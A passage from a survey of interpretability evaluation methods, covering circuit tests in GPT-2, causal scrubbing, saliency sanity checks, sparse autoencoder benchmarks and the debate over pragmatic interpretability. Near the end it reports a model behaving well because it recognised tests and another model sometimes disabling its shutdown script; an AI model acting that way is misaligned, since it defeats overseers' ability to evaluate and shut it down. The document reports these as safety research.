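Patching one part at a time produces a list of parts that matter. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, also from 2022, Wang, Variengien and colleagues tried to explain how such parts work together. They studied how GPT-2 small, a model with 144 attention heads, completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". The model usually chooses "Mary", the indirect object.

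The researchers traced this behaviour to 26 heads. Some detect that "John" has appeared twice. Others use that information to make later heads, called name movers, attend less to "John". The name movers then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it to the output. A few heads work against the name movers, and a few backup heads take over if the name movers fail.

Finding these heads took a lot of manual work. When Zhang and Nanda patched each head in turn and kept only those with unusually large effects, they found at most one of the three name movers. They also identified different heads depending on whether they used noise or paired prompts. With noise, one head that helps the model seemed to harm it.

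Wang and colleagues proposed three tests for a circuit. M is the whole model, C is the circuit, K is any group of heads in the circuit, and v is any single head in it. M∖K is the model with K switched off. They switched off a head by replacing its output with its average over similar sentences containing three different names. F is the average difference between the score for the correct name and the score for the repeated one.

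| Test | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | F(C) is close to F(M) | The circuit alone kept 87% of the model's score |
| Completeness | F(C∖K) is close to F(M∖K) for every K | A search for bad cases found a gap as large as 87% of the model's score |
| Minimality | For every v, there is some K such that also removing v from C∖K changes F | Every head changed the score by at least 1% of the model's |

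Completeness is the hardest test because a circuit can do the task while leaving out parts that the model would use in other circumstances. For example, a circuit without the backup heads works well, but if someone switches off the name movers, it fails while the full model still works. Wang and colleagues built such a circuit and found that it was about as faithful as their full circuit but much less complete. They acknowledged that the full circuit also failed completeness in the worst cases. The sentences all came from a few templates, so even a perfect result would have covered only sentences of that form.

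Despite these gaps, the circuit improved on earlier evidence for language models. Wang and colleagues stated beforehand what a good explanation should achieve, and they reported a test that theirs failed.

### Making the explanation predict each swap

Faithfulness tests whether a set of parts can do a task, so a circuit can pass even if the researchers have misunderstood what each part does. Geiger and colleagues had already used a stricter test, which they called an interchange intervention. It swaps activations in the same way as activation patching, but the model's output after the swap has to match the prediction of a written algorithm.

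Their task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ by a single noun. "They are holding flowers" implies "they are holding plants". With "not" in both sentences, the implication runs the other way. The algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the first noun is a kind of the second or the reverse:

1. Set the variable to the relation between the two nouns.
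2. If the sentences contain "not", return the opposite relation.
3. Otherwise, return the relation unchanged.

If BERT follows this algorithm, some activation should play the role of the variable. Replacing that activation with one from another example should change BERT's answer exactly when the two examples have different noun relations. Suppose BERT correctly judges that "not trees" implies "not elms". Swapping in the activation from an example where the first noun is "pugs" and the second is "dogs" should make BERT answer that the second sentence does not follow.

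Geiger and colleagues considered 36 locations in BERT, chose the most promising one after preliminary tests, and made about seven million swaps there, one for every pair of their 2,678 examples. They found groups of 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples within which every swap had the predicted result. If the swaps had affected the output at random, the expected number of groups with more than 20 examples would have been below one in 100 million. So BERT follows the algorithm on these examples, but the largest group contains less than 4% of the data. Geiger and colleagues claimed only that BERT partly implements the algorithm, and noted that it might store the variable in different places for different sentences, which their test at a single location would miss.

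Causal scrubbing, introduced in 2022 by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues at Redwood Research, extends this idea to a whole explanation. The researcher first states what information each part of the network carries. A program then replaces each part's activation with its activation on a randomly chosen input that should be equivalent under the explanation. For example, if a head is supposed to detect only whether a name is repeated, its activation on a sentence with a repeated name can be replaced with its activation on any other such sentence. Parts that are irrelevant under the explanation get activations from arbitrary inputs. If the model's performance drops, the explanation has left out something that the model uses.

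When the Redwood team used causal scrubbing to test a simple account of induction heads in a small language model, the model lost much of its performance, and the team had to add details to the account to recover more of it. An explanation can also pass the test without being useful. For example, the claim that every part carries all the information in its input would pass perfectly, because the program could never swap in anything different. A good score is therefore stronger evidence when the explanation is specific enough to allow many swaps.

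### How causal tests can mislead

Meng and colleagues had used causal tracing to decide where to edit a fact. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested whether tracing was a good guide for this. They edited facts at different layers of GPT-J, an open language model, and compared each edit's success with the tracing effect at that layer. Once they knew which layer was edited, knowing the tracing effect barely helped them predict whether the edit would work. Edits often succeeded in layers where tracing had found little effect.

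This makes a successful edit weaker evidence that tracing has found where a fact is stored. It is less damaging to tracing itself, because a model may normally use information in one place even if someone can override it in another. More detailed localization may still help. In *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024), Guo, Syed and colleagues found that edits lasted better across different wordings of a question when they targeted the parts of the model that look up a fact instead of the parts that most affect the output.

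Another objection concerns patching a single direction within a layer's activations instead of the whole layer. In 2023 Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed that such a patch can change the output through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. One tracks a concept, at 1 for the clean prompt and −1 for the corrupted one, but later layers ignore it. The other is 0 for both prompts, but later layers would respond if it changed. The activations are then (1, 0) and (−1, 0). A researcher patches along the diagonal between the two numbers, which means adding (1, 1) to the corrupted activation:

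(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The second number is now 1, although it was 0 in both of the original runs. The patch has used a number that doesn't affect the output to switch on the second. The output therefore changes as it would if the researcher had found the concept, even though the researcher hasn't. Makelov and colleagues found examples of this in practice and argued that these cases could also explain why edits work in unexpected places.

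Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who had helped develop methods for finding such directions, replied in 2024 that the definition of an illusion was too broad because it also covered explanations that most researchers would accept. When a network spreads a concept over many neurons, the best direction will often include a component that later layers ignore. They attributed the practical examples to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions. The objection to the definition is fair, but the arithmetic still holds, and a change in the output is not enough to show that a direction carries the concept in normal use. Makelov and colleagues did not reject the method, and gave a successful example from the indirect object task, where they knew from earlier work on the circuit where to look.

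Networks can also compensate for damage. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which later parts made up for about 70% of the lost contribution when researchers ablated an attention layer. If a head normally adds 2 to the score of the right answer, switching it off might lower the score by only 0.6, making its effect look less than a third of its real size. Compensation also varies between inputs, so it can change the apparent ranking of parts. Models can also recover from damaged inputs. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) used patching to study how language models do this when some of the numbers in a prompt are corrupted, and found that most of the recovery happens at a few token positions.

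Different ways of switching a part off give different scores. Morcos and colleagues found in 2018 that setting neurons in their CIFAR-10 networks to their average activation did more damage than setting them to zero. Language researchers often prefer averages, arguing that zero has no special meaning for most activations. In 2024 Miller, Chughtai and Saunders re-examined published circuits, including the one for indirect objects, in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. The faithfulness scores changed substantially depending on what replaced the missing activations and whether whole heads were removed or only the connections between them.

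The type of ablation partly determines what a circuit has to do. If researchers replace the outputs of the heads outside the circuit with their averages over similar sentences, those heads still provide the information that the next word should be a name, so the circuit only has to choose the right name. If researchers replace the outputs with zeros, the circuit has to supply that information too. Wang and colleagues' figure of 87% therefore applies to one kind of ablation, and comparing it with a score from another kind gives little evidence about which circuit is better. Tests on networks with known circuits can help establish which procedure to trust.

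### What a part does

Ablating a part or swapping its activations can show that the part affects the output, but several accounts of what the part does may fit the same effect. Removing AlexNet's bed neuron would make the network worse at recognizing bedrooms even if the neuron actually detected pillows. Hu and colleagues distinguish a part's causal relevance (whether it affects the output) from its causal role (what it does).

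When researchers briefly silence one region of a zebra finch's brain, the bird's song is disrupted, but when they destroy the region permanently, the song recovers. The sudden silence had disturbed other regions that depended on its activity, so the first experiment alone would have made the region seem more important to singing than it is. Ablating an attention head raises the same problem, because the result depends on both what the head does and how the rest of the model responds to losing it.

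Hu and colleagues recommend stating what operation a part performs and working out what else should follow. For example, if a head copies the name it attends to, changing where it attends should change which name it promotes and have little effect on other words. Interchange interventions are designed to test such predictions, and the indirect object study made some for individual heads. An average effect from activation patching doesn't test them. For the curve detectors, researchers could check the proposed operation directly against the weights.

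### Circuit tests in vision transformers

By 2026 vision researchers were borrowing the activation-swapping methods that language researchers had developed. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits in the image classifier ViT-B and a version of CLIP. Their circuits consist of connections between attention heads and layers of neurons, so they also describe how information travels, whereas earlier vision circuits were mostly sets of neurons or features.

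Replacing "Eiffel Tower" with "Colosseum" has no obvious equivalent in images, since an object covers many patches. Żukowska and colleagues used one program to cut the object, such as a zebra, out of each photograph and another to fill the hole with plausible background. The original photograph served as the clean input and the edited one as the corrupted input. The search goes through the connections one at a time, replacing each one's activation with its activation on the corrupted input. If the network's output for "zebra" hardly changes, the connection stays corrupted and is excluded from the circuit. The remaining connections form the circuit for that class.

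In ViT-B, circuits with fewer than 10% of the connections classified images of their class almost perfectly. They were about ten times smaller than equally accurate circuits found by the best of the faster methods adapted from language research. Similar classes also had similar circuits. The circuit for one corgi breed shared far more connections with the circuit for the other breed than with the circuit for revolvers.

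The main score is accuracy on images of the circuit's own class, so it doesn't measure whether the circuit would also reject other animals. The team partly addressed this by combining the circuits of two classes and showing that the combined circuit could tell the classes apart. The edited photographs also keep their backgrounds. If the network uses dry grass as evidence for a zebra, that evidence is the same in both runs and the search won't find it. This keeps the circuit focused on the object but may leave out part of how the network recognizes zebras.

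Żukowska and colleagues also tested whether they could use circuits to change the network's behaviour. Writing a misleading word on a photograph can make CLIP name the word instead of the object. The team found circuits for this effect and suppressed the word's signal in them. With large text, the attack's success rate fell from 39.1% to 2.8%, while accuracy on normal photographs fell only from 57.0% to 55.8%. The defence against text around the edge of the image reduced normal accuracy more, from 57.1% to 49.9%. Random circuits of the same size did not have the same effect. This is good evidence that the circuits carry the text's influence, but it doesn't show how they turn letters into a wrong answer.

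When Żukowska and colleagues repeated the search for one class with different photographs, the circuits overlapped by 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 means identical. They attribute the differences to redundancy, meaning that several overlapping circuits can do the same job, and suggest that a search should produce a range of plausible circuits instead of a single answer. Redundancy would fit the backup heads in GPT-2. But small differences between the photographs could also change the results of a search that removes connections one at a time, and the overlap alone isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

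## Comparison with random networks and simple methods

An intervention can have the predicted effect for uninteresting reasons, so Żukowska and colleagues repeated theirs with random circuits of the same size. Other kinds of evidence need similar comparisons. If a method gives equally convincing results on an untrained network, those results are little evidence of what a trained network has learned. If a much simpler method performs a task equally well, success at that task is weak support for the more complex method's account of the network. Vision researchers began testing saliency maps this way in 2018. For sparse autoencoders, most of the equivalent tests came in 2025 or later.

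### Saliency maps of untrained networks

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) took a version of Inception trained on ImageNet and replaced its weights with random numbers, one layer at a time from the top down, until the whole network was random. After each step they made a saliency map for the same photograph and compared it with the original. A network with random weights can't recognize a bird, so a map that explains how the trained network recognizes one should change.

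The plain gradient map changed when the weights were randomized, and so did Grad-CAM, which highlights regions where activations in the last convolutional layer contribute to the class score. Guided backpropagation sets negative values to zero as it calculates the gradient backwards through the network, which produces much sharper pictures, but these were almost the same when every weight was random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation maps together, also failed the test.

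For two other methods, the verdict depended on how the researchers compared the maps. One multiplies each pixel's value by its gradient. With S for the class score and ⊙ for multiplication pixel by pixel, the map is:

E(x) = x ⊙ ∂S/∂x

The other, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over a series of images that fade in from a blank one, then multiplies by the difference between the photograph and the blank. The bird was still visible in both kinds of map after several blocks of layers had been randomized. But the signs, which show whether a pixel counts for or against the answer, bore no relation to the original almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The bird stayed visible because of the multiplication. A black pixel has the value 0, so its product is 0 whatever the weights are. For example, a white digit on a black background stays visible even if the gradient is noise.

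Adebayo and colleagues also trained small networks on images of digits and clothing after shuffling the image labels. These networks memorized over 95% of the training labels but did no better than chance on new images. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit, as if the network had used the digit's shape.

An edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a neural network, produced images strikingly similar to those from guided backpropagation. The researchers showed how this can happen in a network with a single random filter. The gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby positions are active, and that pattern is the same across a uniform area but changes at an edge. Outlines can therefore appear in a map without any learning, and someone who sees the outline of a bird may easily conclude that the network relied on the bird.

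### What the randomization test can settle

Passing the test is weak evidence for a method, because it shows only that the method's map depends on the network's weights. A method that shuffled the pixels in an order set by the weights would also pass.

Failing the sanity check is also less conclusive than it first appeared. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the images. If a photograph has one prominent object, a correct map of the trained network highlights that object, and a map of a random network may highlight it too because most of the edges are there. The 2021 study therefore used images with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained networks to name only one. A correct map should then highlight the relevant object and differ from a random network's map. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed this version.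 Guided backpropagation's failure on ImageNet is still a good reason not to trust its maps there, but it doesn't show that the method ignores the weights in every setting.

The test spread anyway. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) extended it to text and found that, for images, all methods that leave the gradient calculation unmodified were sensitive to random weights. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) still ran it as a routine step on the maps from a new image classifier.

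### Removing pixels and retraining

One could also check a map by deleting the pixels it marks as important and seeing whether the network's accuracy falls. The trouble is that deletion leaves holes that never occurred in training, and the holes alone could confuse the network. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Hooker, Erhan and colleagues dealt with this by retraining:

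1. Rank the pixels of every training and test image by their importance in the map.
2. Replace the top share, from 10% to 90%, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered images and measure its accuracy.
4. Compare this with the accuracy of a network trained on images that lost the same share of pixels at random.

ImageNet images are so redundant that networks still classified over 60% of test images correctly with a random 90% of the pixels removed. Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation were no better than random selection at finding pixels whose removal would reduce accuracy. Two methods that compute gradients for many noisy copies of an image, then square them or take their variance, did much better.

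The plain gradient had passed Adebayo and colleagues' test, so sensitivity to the weights and usefulness for finding informative pixels are different properties. The retraining test also has a weakness, because it measures the accuracy of a new network rather than the one the map was supposed to explain. Suppose the original network recognizes a bird by its beak and the map correctly marks the beak. When the beak is removed, a new network may learn to recognize the feet instead. Its accuracy then hardly falls, so the map scores badly even though it was correct.

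### Control tasks for probes

Language researchers learned a similar lesson from probes, the classifiers they train on a model's activations. If a probe identifies parts of speech accurately, the model may represent them, or the probe may only have learned to assign them itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang separated these by inventing a task that the model couldn't possibly have learned. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random category and kept it fixed, so that "dog" might belong to category 17 wherever it appeared. A probe can do well on this only by memorizing which word has which category. They then calculated:

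selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

On the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model, a linear probe identified parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy, and a probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3%. But the linear probe's selectivity, its accuracy on real categories minus its accuracy on random ones, was 26.0 points. The larger probe's was 4.5, because it could memorize random categories almost as well as it learned real ones. Accuracy was slightly higher on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but selectivity was higher on the second, so the control changed which layer appeared to represent parts of speech better.

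### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

When circuits researchers at Anthropic took up sparse autoencoders in 2023, they compared their one-layer transformer with a random one, and the scores for feature descriptions differed clearly between the two. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* that this result did not carry over to larger models.

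They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They tested the trained models, the same models before training, and versions whose weights they had replaced with noise of the same mean and variance. In one variant they kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for tokens at the input. As a negative control, they fed the trained model a new random vector every time a token appeared. They trained sparse autoencoders on each model, had a language model describe 100 random features from each autoencoder, and scored the descriptions by fuzzing, the test with highlighted words.

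In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped across the layers, and only the negative control scored close to chance. But in the 70-million-parameter model, the random networks scored noticeably lower than the trained ones. On common measures of how well the autoencoder reconstructs activations, trained and random networks were much closer to each other than to the control.

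A likely reason is that random weights scramble their input consistently. If "dog" always enters as the same vector, later layers will also contain something distinctive for "dog". An autoencoder can find it, and the description "the word dog" will score well. Heap and colleagues measured how far each feature was tied to particular tokens. If p_t is the share of the feature's activation that falls on token t among its strongest examples, the spread is:

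H = − Σ_t p_t log p_t

This measure is 0 for a feature that responds to a single token and grows as the activation spreads over more tokens. In the trained models it rose from layer to layer, as expected if later features are more abstract. In the random models it tended to be lower, and the features did not become more complex with depth.

Trained and random networks do differ, but the usual scores don't reflect the difference. The result from Heap and colleagues rules out using a high average score as evidence of learned computation, and many papers had offered little other evidence. They state explicitly that they don't claim autoencoders find nothing in trained models. They tested one family of models, and other researchers had found that in chess, autoencoders recover far more structure from trained transformers than from random ones.

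### Random parts inside the autoencoder

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model intact and randomized the autoencoder. In one version, they fixed the dictionary's directions at random values and trained only the rest. In another, they instead fixed the encoder, which determines what activates each dictionary entry. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, the directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

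On Gemma 2 2B, the soft-frozen version nearly matched the fully trained one. Its feature descriptions scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained version. When the researchers used the best single feature to detect a concept such as a text's language or sentiment, accuracy was 0.69, compared with 0.72. On a test of editing one fact about a city without changing others, it scored 0.73, compared with 0.72. It explained 79% of the variance in the activations, compared with 85%.

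Soft-frozen directions are only partly random, so these figures are less damaging than they look. A cosine similarity of 0.8 lets a direction turn by up to 37 degrees, which leaves training free to determine where up to 36% of its squared length points. That is a large change in a space with 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions are almost always close to a right angle apart. The versions with fully fixed parts are a fairer test, and they did clearly worse on two measures. With fixed directions, the autoencoder explained only 58% of the variance and scored 0.57 to 0.62 on editing facts. But on detecting concepts, even fixed random directions matched full training at one setting, with a score of 0.70. With more than 70,000 entries to choose from, one will often line up with a concept by chance. The study therefore casts the most doubt on the concept-detection score.

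Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some active far more often than others. Three of the four autoencoder designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, nearly all of them among the most frequently active, though the reconstructions explained about 71% of the variance. They present their results as a criticism of how the field evaluates autoencoders, not of the autoencoders themselves.

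### Probing with features

If a sparse autoencoder finds the concepts a model uses, it should make some practical task easier. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this on probing, under conditions chosen because they might favour autoencoders. With very few examples or many wrong labels, an ordinary probe can fit accidental patterns in the data, which a probe limited to a few meaningful features might avoid.

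They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as telling whether a headline had appeared on the front page. For each task they picked the autoencoder features whose average activation differed most between the two classes:

d_i = | average of f_i over "yes" examples − average of f_i over "no" examples |

Kantamneni and colleagues trained a probe on the top 16 or 128 autoencoder features and compared it with five ordinary methods applied directly to the activations of Gemma 2 9B. A researcher who tries many autoencoders and reports the best test result will often see an improvement by luck. To avoid this, the team selected whichever method did best on validation data, then measured whether adding autoencoder probes to the set of methods improved results on separate test data.

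With plenty of balanced data, adding autoencoder probes to the practitioner's options slightly lowered average performance. The practitioner chose one for 14 of the 113 tasks. The researchers then cut the training set to as few as two examples, varied the share of "yes" examples from 5% to 95%, and gave up to half the examples random wrong labels. For the wrong-label test, they compared one autoencoder probe directly with one ordinary probe. Autoencoder probes gave no meaningful average gain in any of these conditions. On eight tasks where the test data differed from the training data, for example because the text was in another language, they often generalized worse than ordinary probes.

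The features' descriptions helped somewhat to explain why. A probe for the phrase "living room" relied partly on a feature for objects and materials in scientific experiments. When the team had a language model rank the features by relevance and kept only the top-ranked one, the probe transferred better to the altered texts. The descriptions also helped expose mislabelled data and accidental patterns in datasets, but Kantamneni and colleagues found that simple methods without an autoencoder could achieve similar results.

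### AxBench

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared how well methods detect a concept in text and steer a model to write about it. For each of four layers in two Gemma 2 models, they took 500 concepts from the published descriptions of autoencoder features. For every concept, a language model wrote a training set of 144 examples and a harder test set, which included texts that use a related word in a different sense.

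To steer, most of the methods add a multiple of one direction w to the model's activations h as it writes:

h ← h + α · w

They differ in how they find w. The simplest, difference in means, subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. The researchers chose the strength α separately for each concept and method. A language model then rated each response from 0 to 2 for including the concept (c), following the user's instruction (i) and fluency (f), and they combined the ratings as a harmonic mean:

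score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

A response that scores 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5 overall, but one that scores 0 on any of the three gets 0, so a method can't succeed by making the model write incoherently about the Golden Gate Bridge.

| Method | Detection (0.5 is guessing) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both jobs | 0.938 | 0.543 |
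| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not applicable |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen with the training set | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Asking the model to mention a concept steered its output better than every tested method that changes its activations. A simple alternative to sparse autoencoders is to subtract the model's average activation on text without the concept from its average on text with it. This outperformed the autoencoders at both detecting concepts and steering output, with far less computation.

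The last two rows suggest that bad descriptions explain much of the failure at detection. When Wu and colleagues ignored the descriptions and used the labelled examples to choose the feature that best detected the concept, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, about the same as the score for counting words. They acknowledged that the automatic descriptions lean towards single words and miss more abstract meanings. But choosing better features did not improve steering. Good detection does not guarantee good steering in general, since the linear probe was among the best detectors but steered worse than the autoencoders.

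### Google DeepMind's negative results

The result that changed the most minds came from Google DeepMind, which had trained and released Gemma Scope, the autoencoders that AxBench tested. In March 2025 its interpretability team published *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*, by Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues. The team tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompts that did not appear in training, such as new jailbreaks. An ordinary linear probe on the activations did very well. Probes built from a few autoencoder features did worse, especially on the unfamiliar prompts, where the team had hoped interpretable features would help. Training autoencoders on chat data closed about half of the gap.

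The team stopped giving priority to basic research on autoencoders, though it had found them helpful for noticing problems in datasets. Nanda, Smith and colleagues later described them as powerful for discovering things that nobody had thought to look for, such as features that mark whether a model has information about a person or place. The team now thinks that researchers who already know what they want to find do better to build a dataset for it.

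The best defence of autoencoders against all three studies is that autoencoders can propose a concept that no one has named, whereas difference in means and probes need examples of the concept. Tests that begin with a named concept can't measure that advantage. Supporters of autoencoders had also expected them to find a cleaner direction for a concept than simple methods can, and these tests do show that they don't.

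### The reply on steering

In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen argued in *Steering LLMs?* that AxBench had underrated autoencoders by relying on poor labels. They replaced the automatic descriptions with tags that people had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They labeled a feature "baseball" if it was active throughout posts tagged "baseball" and rarely elsewhere. They dropped tags that were too rare, filtered out features with little direct effect on the model's output, and kept the 50 best matches for each site. Then they steered Gemma 2 9B with these features and scored the results by AxBench's rules.

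On several of the sites, the features roughly matched AxBench's score for LoRA. They scored below prompting overall but came close to it on the concept rating alone. So some autoencoder features control what their labels describe, and do so much better than the AxBench average suggested.

The comparison with LoRA is less impressive than it looks, because Jørgensen and Hansen compared a selection of their best features for popular topics with LoRA's AxBench score, which covers a sample of 500 often obscure concepts. Prompting also scored higher on their labels than on AxBench's, which suggests that their concepts were easier. They say AxBench used one steering strength for every feature, but Wu and colleagues report choosing it for each concept, so this probably doesn't explain the difference in scores. Their labels also come from human-tagged data, so the method loses part of the advantage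 of not needing such data. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering a form of controlled damage to the model, and see its value in research, as a causal check that a feature's label is right.

They also found responses on the right topic to which AxBench's automatic judge had given a concept score of 0. Benchmarks need checking too.

### Should a young field have benchmarks?

These results reflect a disagreement about how to judge research in a field that is still working out its questions. In *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (2024), Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn of Anthropic defended qualitative work, arguing that a summary number discards most of what a researcher sees, and that rich, unexpected structure in observations can itself be convincing evidence if the measuring process couldn't have produced it. Early biologists, for example, learned that tissue consists of cells by looking through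 a microscope, without needing a metric. If a field settles on metrics before it understands its subject, it may spend years improving the wrong ones.

Autoencoder research is an example of that danger. Nanda, Smith and colleagues recall spending much of 2024 designing autoencoders that reconstructed activations more accurately with the same number of active features. They could measure the improvement, but the error was still well above zero, and they couldn't say what they had learned about a model by reducing it.

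Christopher Potts of Stanford, one of the researchers behind AxBench, has some sympathy with Olah and Jermyn's view but argued in 2026 that new ideas struggle to break through without benchmarks. He thinks people will look at an unfashionable method if it does well on a shared test, but that otherwise attention goes to whoever is already prominent and everyone else has to keep justifying their assumptions. His example is linguistics, where Noam Chomsky has presented Minimalism as an exploratory "program" for more than 30 years. In Potts's account, interpretability researchers converged on autoencoders after Anthropic's 2024 demonstration of a Claude model that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge, although the demonstration included no comparison with prompting. He says most negative results then changed few minds until influential insiders began to report them.

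The dates fit this account reasonably well, though insiders and critics are not clearly separate groups. Nanda and Rajamanoharan, both of Google DeepMind, also co-wrote the probing study. Potts, who helped build the benchmark, has a stake in the argument as well.

The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Benchmarks rank methods on a task, and Olah and Jermyn reasonably object that the task may be the wrong one. A control, such as a random network, tests whether an observation could have arisen without any learning, and their own standard of evidence requires checking this. Researchers can examine features from a random transformer as openly and qualitatively as features from a trained one. The field's youth doesn't justify omitting this control, particularly after random directions in BERT had looked as interpretable as its neurons in 2021.

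### Concrete tasks or full reverse engineering

In December 2025 Nanda, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind drew on their team's experience to recommend that researchers start from a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, then choose a "proxy task". This is a task that researchers can measure on today's models and where success would change their minds. The team advised trying prompting, reading the model's written reasoning, probes and steering before more elaborate methods. It also recommended giving open-ended exploration a time limit, perhaps two weeks, and ending it with an attempt to show that the findings make some task possible.

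*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) argues for judging methods on concrete tasks, and its main example comes from Anthropic. When the company tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had dropped to 0%. The model had become better at recognizing tests and behaved well in them. When Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a direction associated with recognizing a test, misaligned behaviour reappeared in about 8% of cases. Autoencoder features did no better than this simple steering, which Nanda used to support the argument. In another case, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down. The DeepMind team read its reasoning, suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it, and told it that shutdown took priority. The model then always complied, and the team didn't need to examine the network's internals.

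Proxy tasks can mislead as well. Nanda, Smith and colleagues warn that a lie detector could score perfectly on a benchmark by catching only models that write "I should lie now", and miss real deception. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly argues that if the field keeps methods that look inside a model only when they beat methods that don't, it will keep whatever improves the metric, including methods that explain nothing. The shutdown case shows how easily this could happen, since the quickest way to find the answer didn't use interpretability at all. Whether that is a loss depends on whether future problems can also be solved by questioning the model and reading what it writes.

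Others object to the short horizon. In the discussion below Nanda, Smith and colleagues' post, one commenter argued that the most important discoveries rarely begin with a plan for their use, and asked what would have become of Newton or Darwin if they had pursued only ideas likely to be useful within ten years. Leo Gao, first author on OpenAI's work on weight-sparse transformers, replied that month with *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, which argues that full understanding is still worth pursuing and cites increasingly simple and faithful circuits as progress. The DeepMind team concedes that undirected science may produce the larger breakthroughs, and its members disagree about how much of it to do. They argue that researchers already tend to do it because it's enjoyable, so the next person to join the field should probably work on something more concrete.

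The two positions are closer than their slogans suggest. Circuits researchers had asked for falsifiable predictions since *Zoom In*, and Nanda, Smith and colleagues accept such predictions as proxy tasks. They also accept complicated methods that demonstrably work, but they no longer accept a better reconstruction score alone as a measure of progress.

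## Known answers by construction: does vision offer a cleaner test?

A method can do well on a practical task and still give a wrong account of the network. To check the account, researchers need a case where they already know the answer, and the surest way to know it is to build the images, the activations or the network themselves. Vision seems well suited to this because a program can draw a bird with or without a beak, although controlling what is in a picture doesn't necessarily tell researchers what a network does with it.

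### Input, concept and mechanism

Researchers can have ground truth about the input (which pixels belong to which object), a concept (whether it is present in an example) or the mechanism (how the network computes its answer). Knowing the first two doesn't reveal the mechanism.

Suppose a researcher stamps a watermark in the corner of every horse picture, then trains a classifier to tell horses from cows. The researcher knows exactly which pixels belong to the watermark and which pictures have one. But the classifier could get a perfect score by recognizing horses, by recognizing the watermark, or by accepting either one as enough, so if a saliency map highlights the horse, the researcher can't tell whether the map is right.

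Erasing the watermark would be a better test of whether the classifier relies on it than finding a neuron that responds only to the watermark, since later layers may not use that neuron's output. If the classifier then fails on horses, it depended on the watermark. If it still succeeds, it may never have used the watermark, or it may have used the horse instead once the watermark was gone. Even a complete failure wouldn't show whether the network had recognized the letters or only detected a bright patch in the corner.

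### Pictures with removable parts

One way around this problem is to compare two networks. In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) pasted each of ten kinds of object, such as dogs and backpacks, onto each of ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. When they removed the objects, the object network's accuracy fell from 91.1% to 9.7%, about the same as guessing, while the scene network's rose from 94.0% to 95.5%. Nobody knows exactly how important a dog is to either network, but it is clearly more important to the object network, so a saliency map should give it more weight for that network.

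They also varied the dog's importance by training scene networks on pictures with dogs in more or fewer kinds of scene. When only bamboo forests contained dogs, removing the dog lowered accuracy on bamboo forests from 97% to 78%. When every kind of scene contained dogs, the dog gave no clue to the scene, and removing it barely changed accuracy. Grad-CAM followed this trend closely. So did TCAV, which measures how sensitive a class's score is to a concept that people define with examples. Guided backpropagation showed the dog's outline however much the dog mattered.

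In *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) reached a very different verdict on Grad-CAM. They rendered 10,000 pictures of three to ten simple solids and asked a network questions such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" The question determines which object matters, so a method can't score well by highlighting whatever stands out. They measured how much of a saliency map falls on the right object:

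mass accuracy = relevance inside the object / relevance in the whole image

On simple questions that the network answered correctly, layer-wise relevance propagation performed best. It passes the score for an answer back through the network, dividing it at each step according to what each neuron contributed. It averaged 0.85, compared with 0.71 for integrated gradients, 0.58 for guided backpropagation, 0.49 for the plain gradient and 0.09 for Grad-CAM, which came last.

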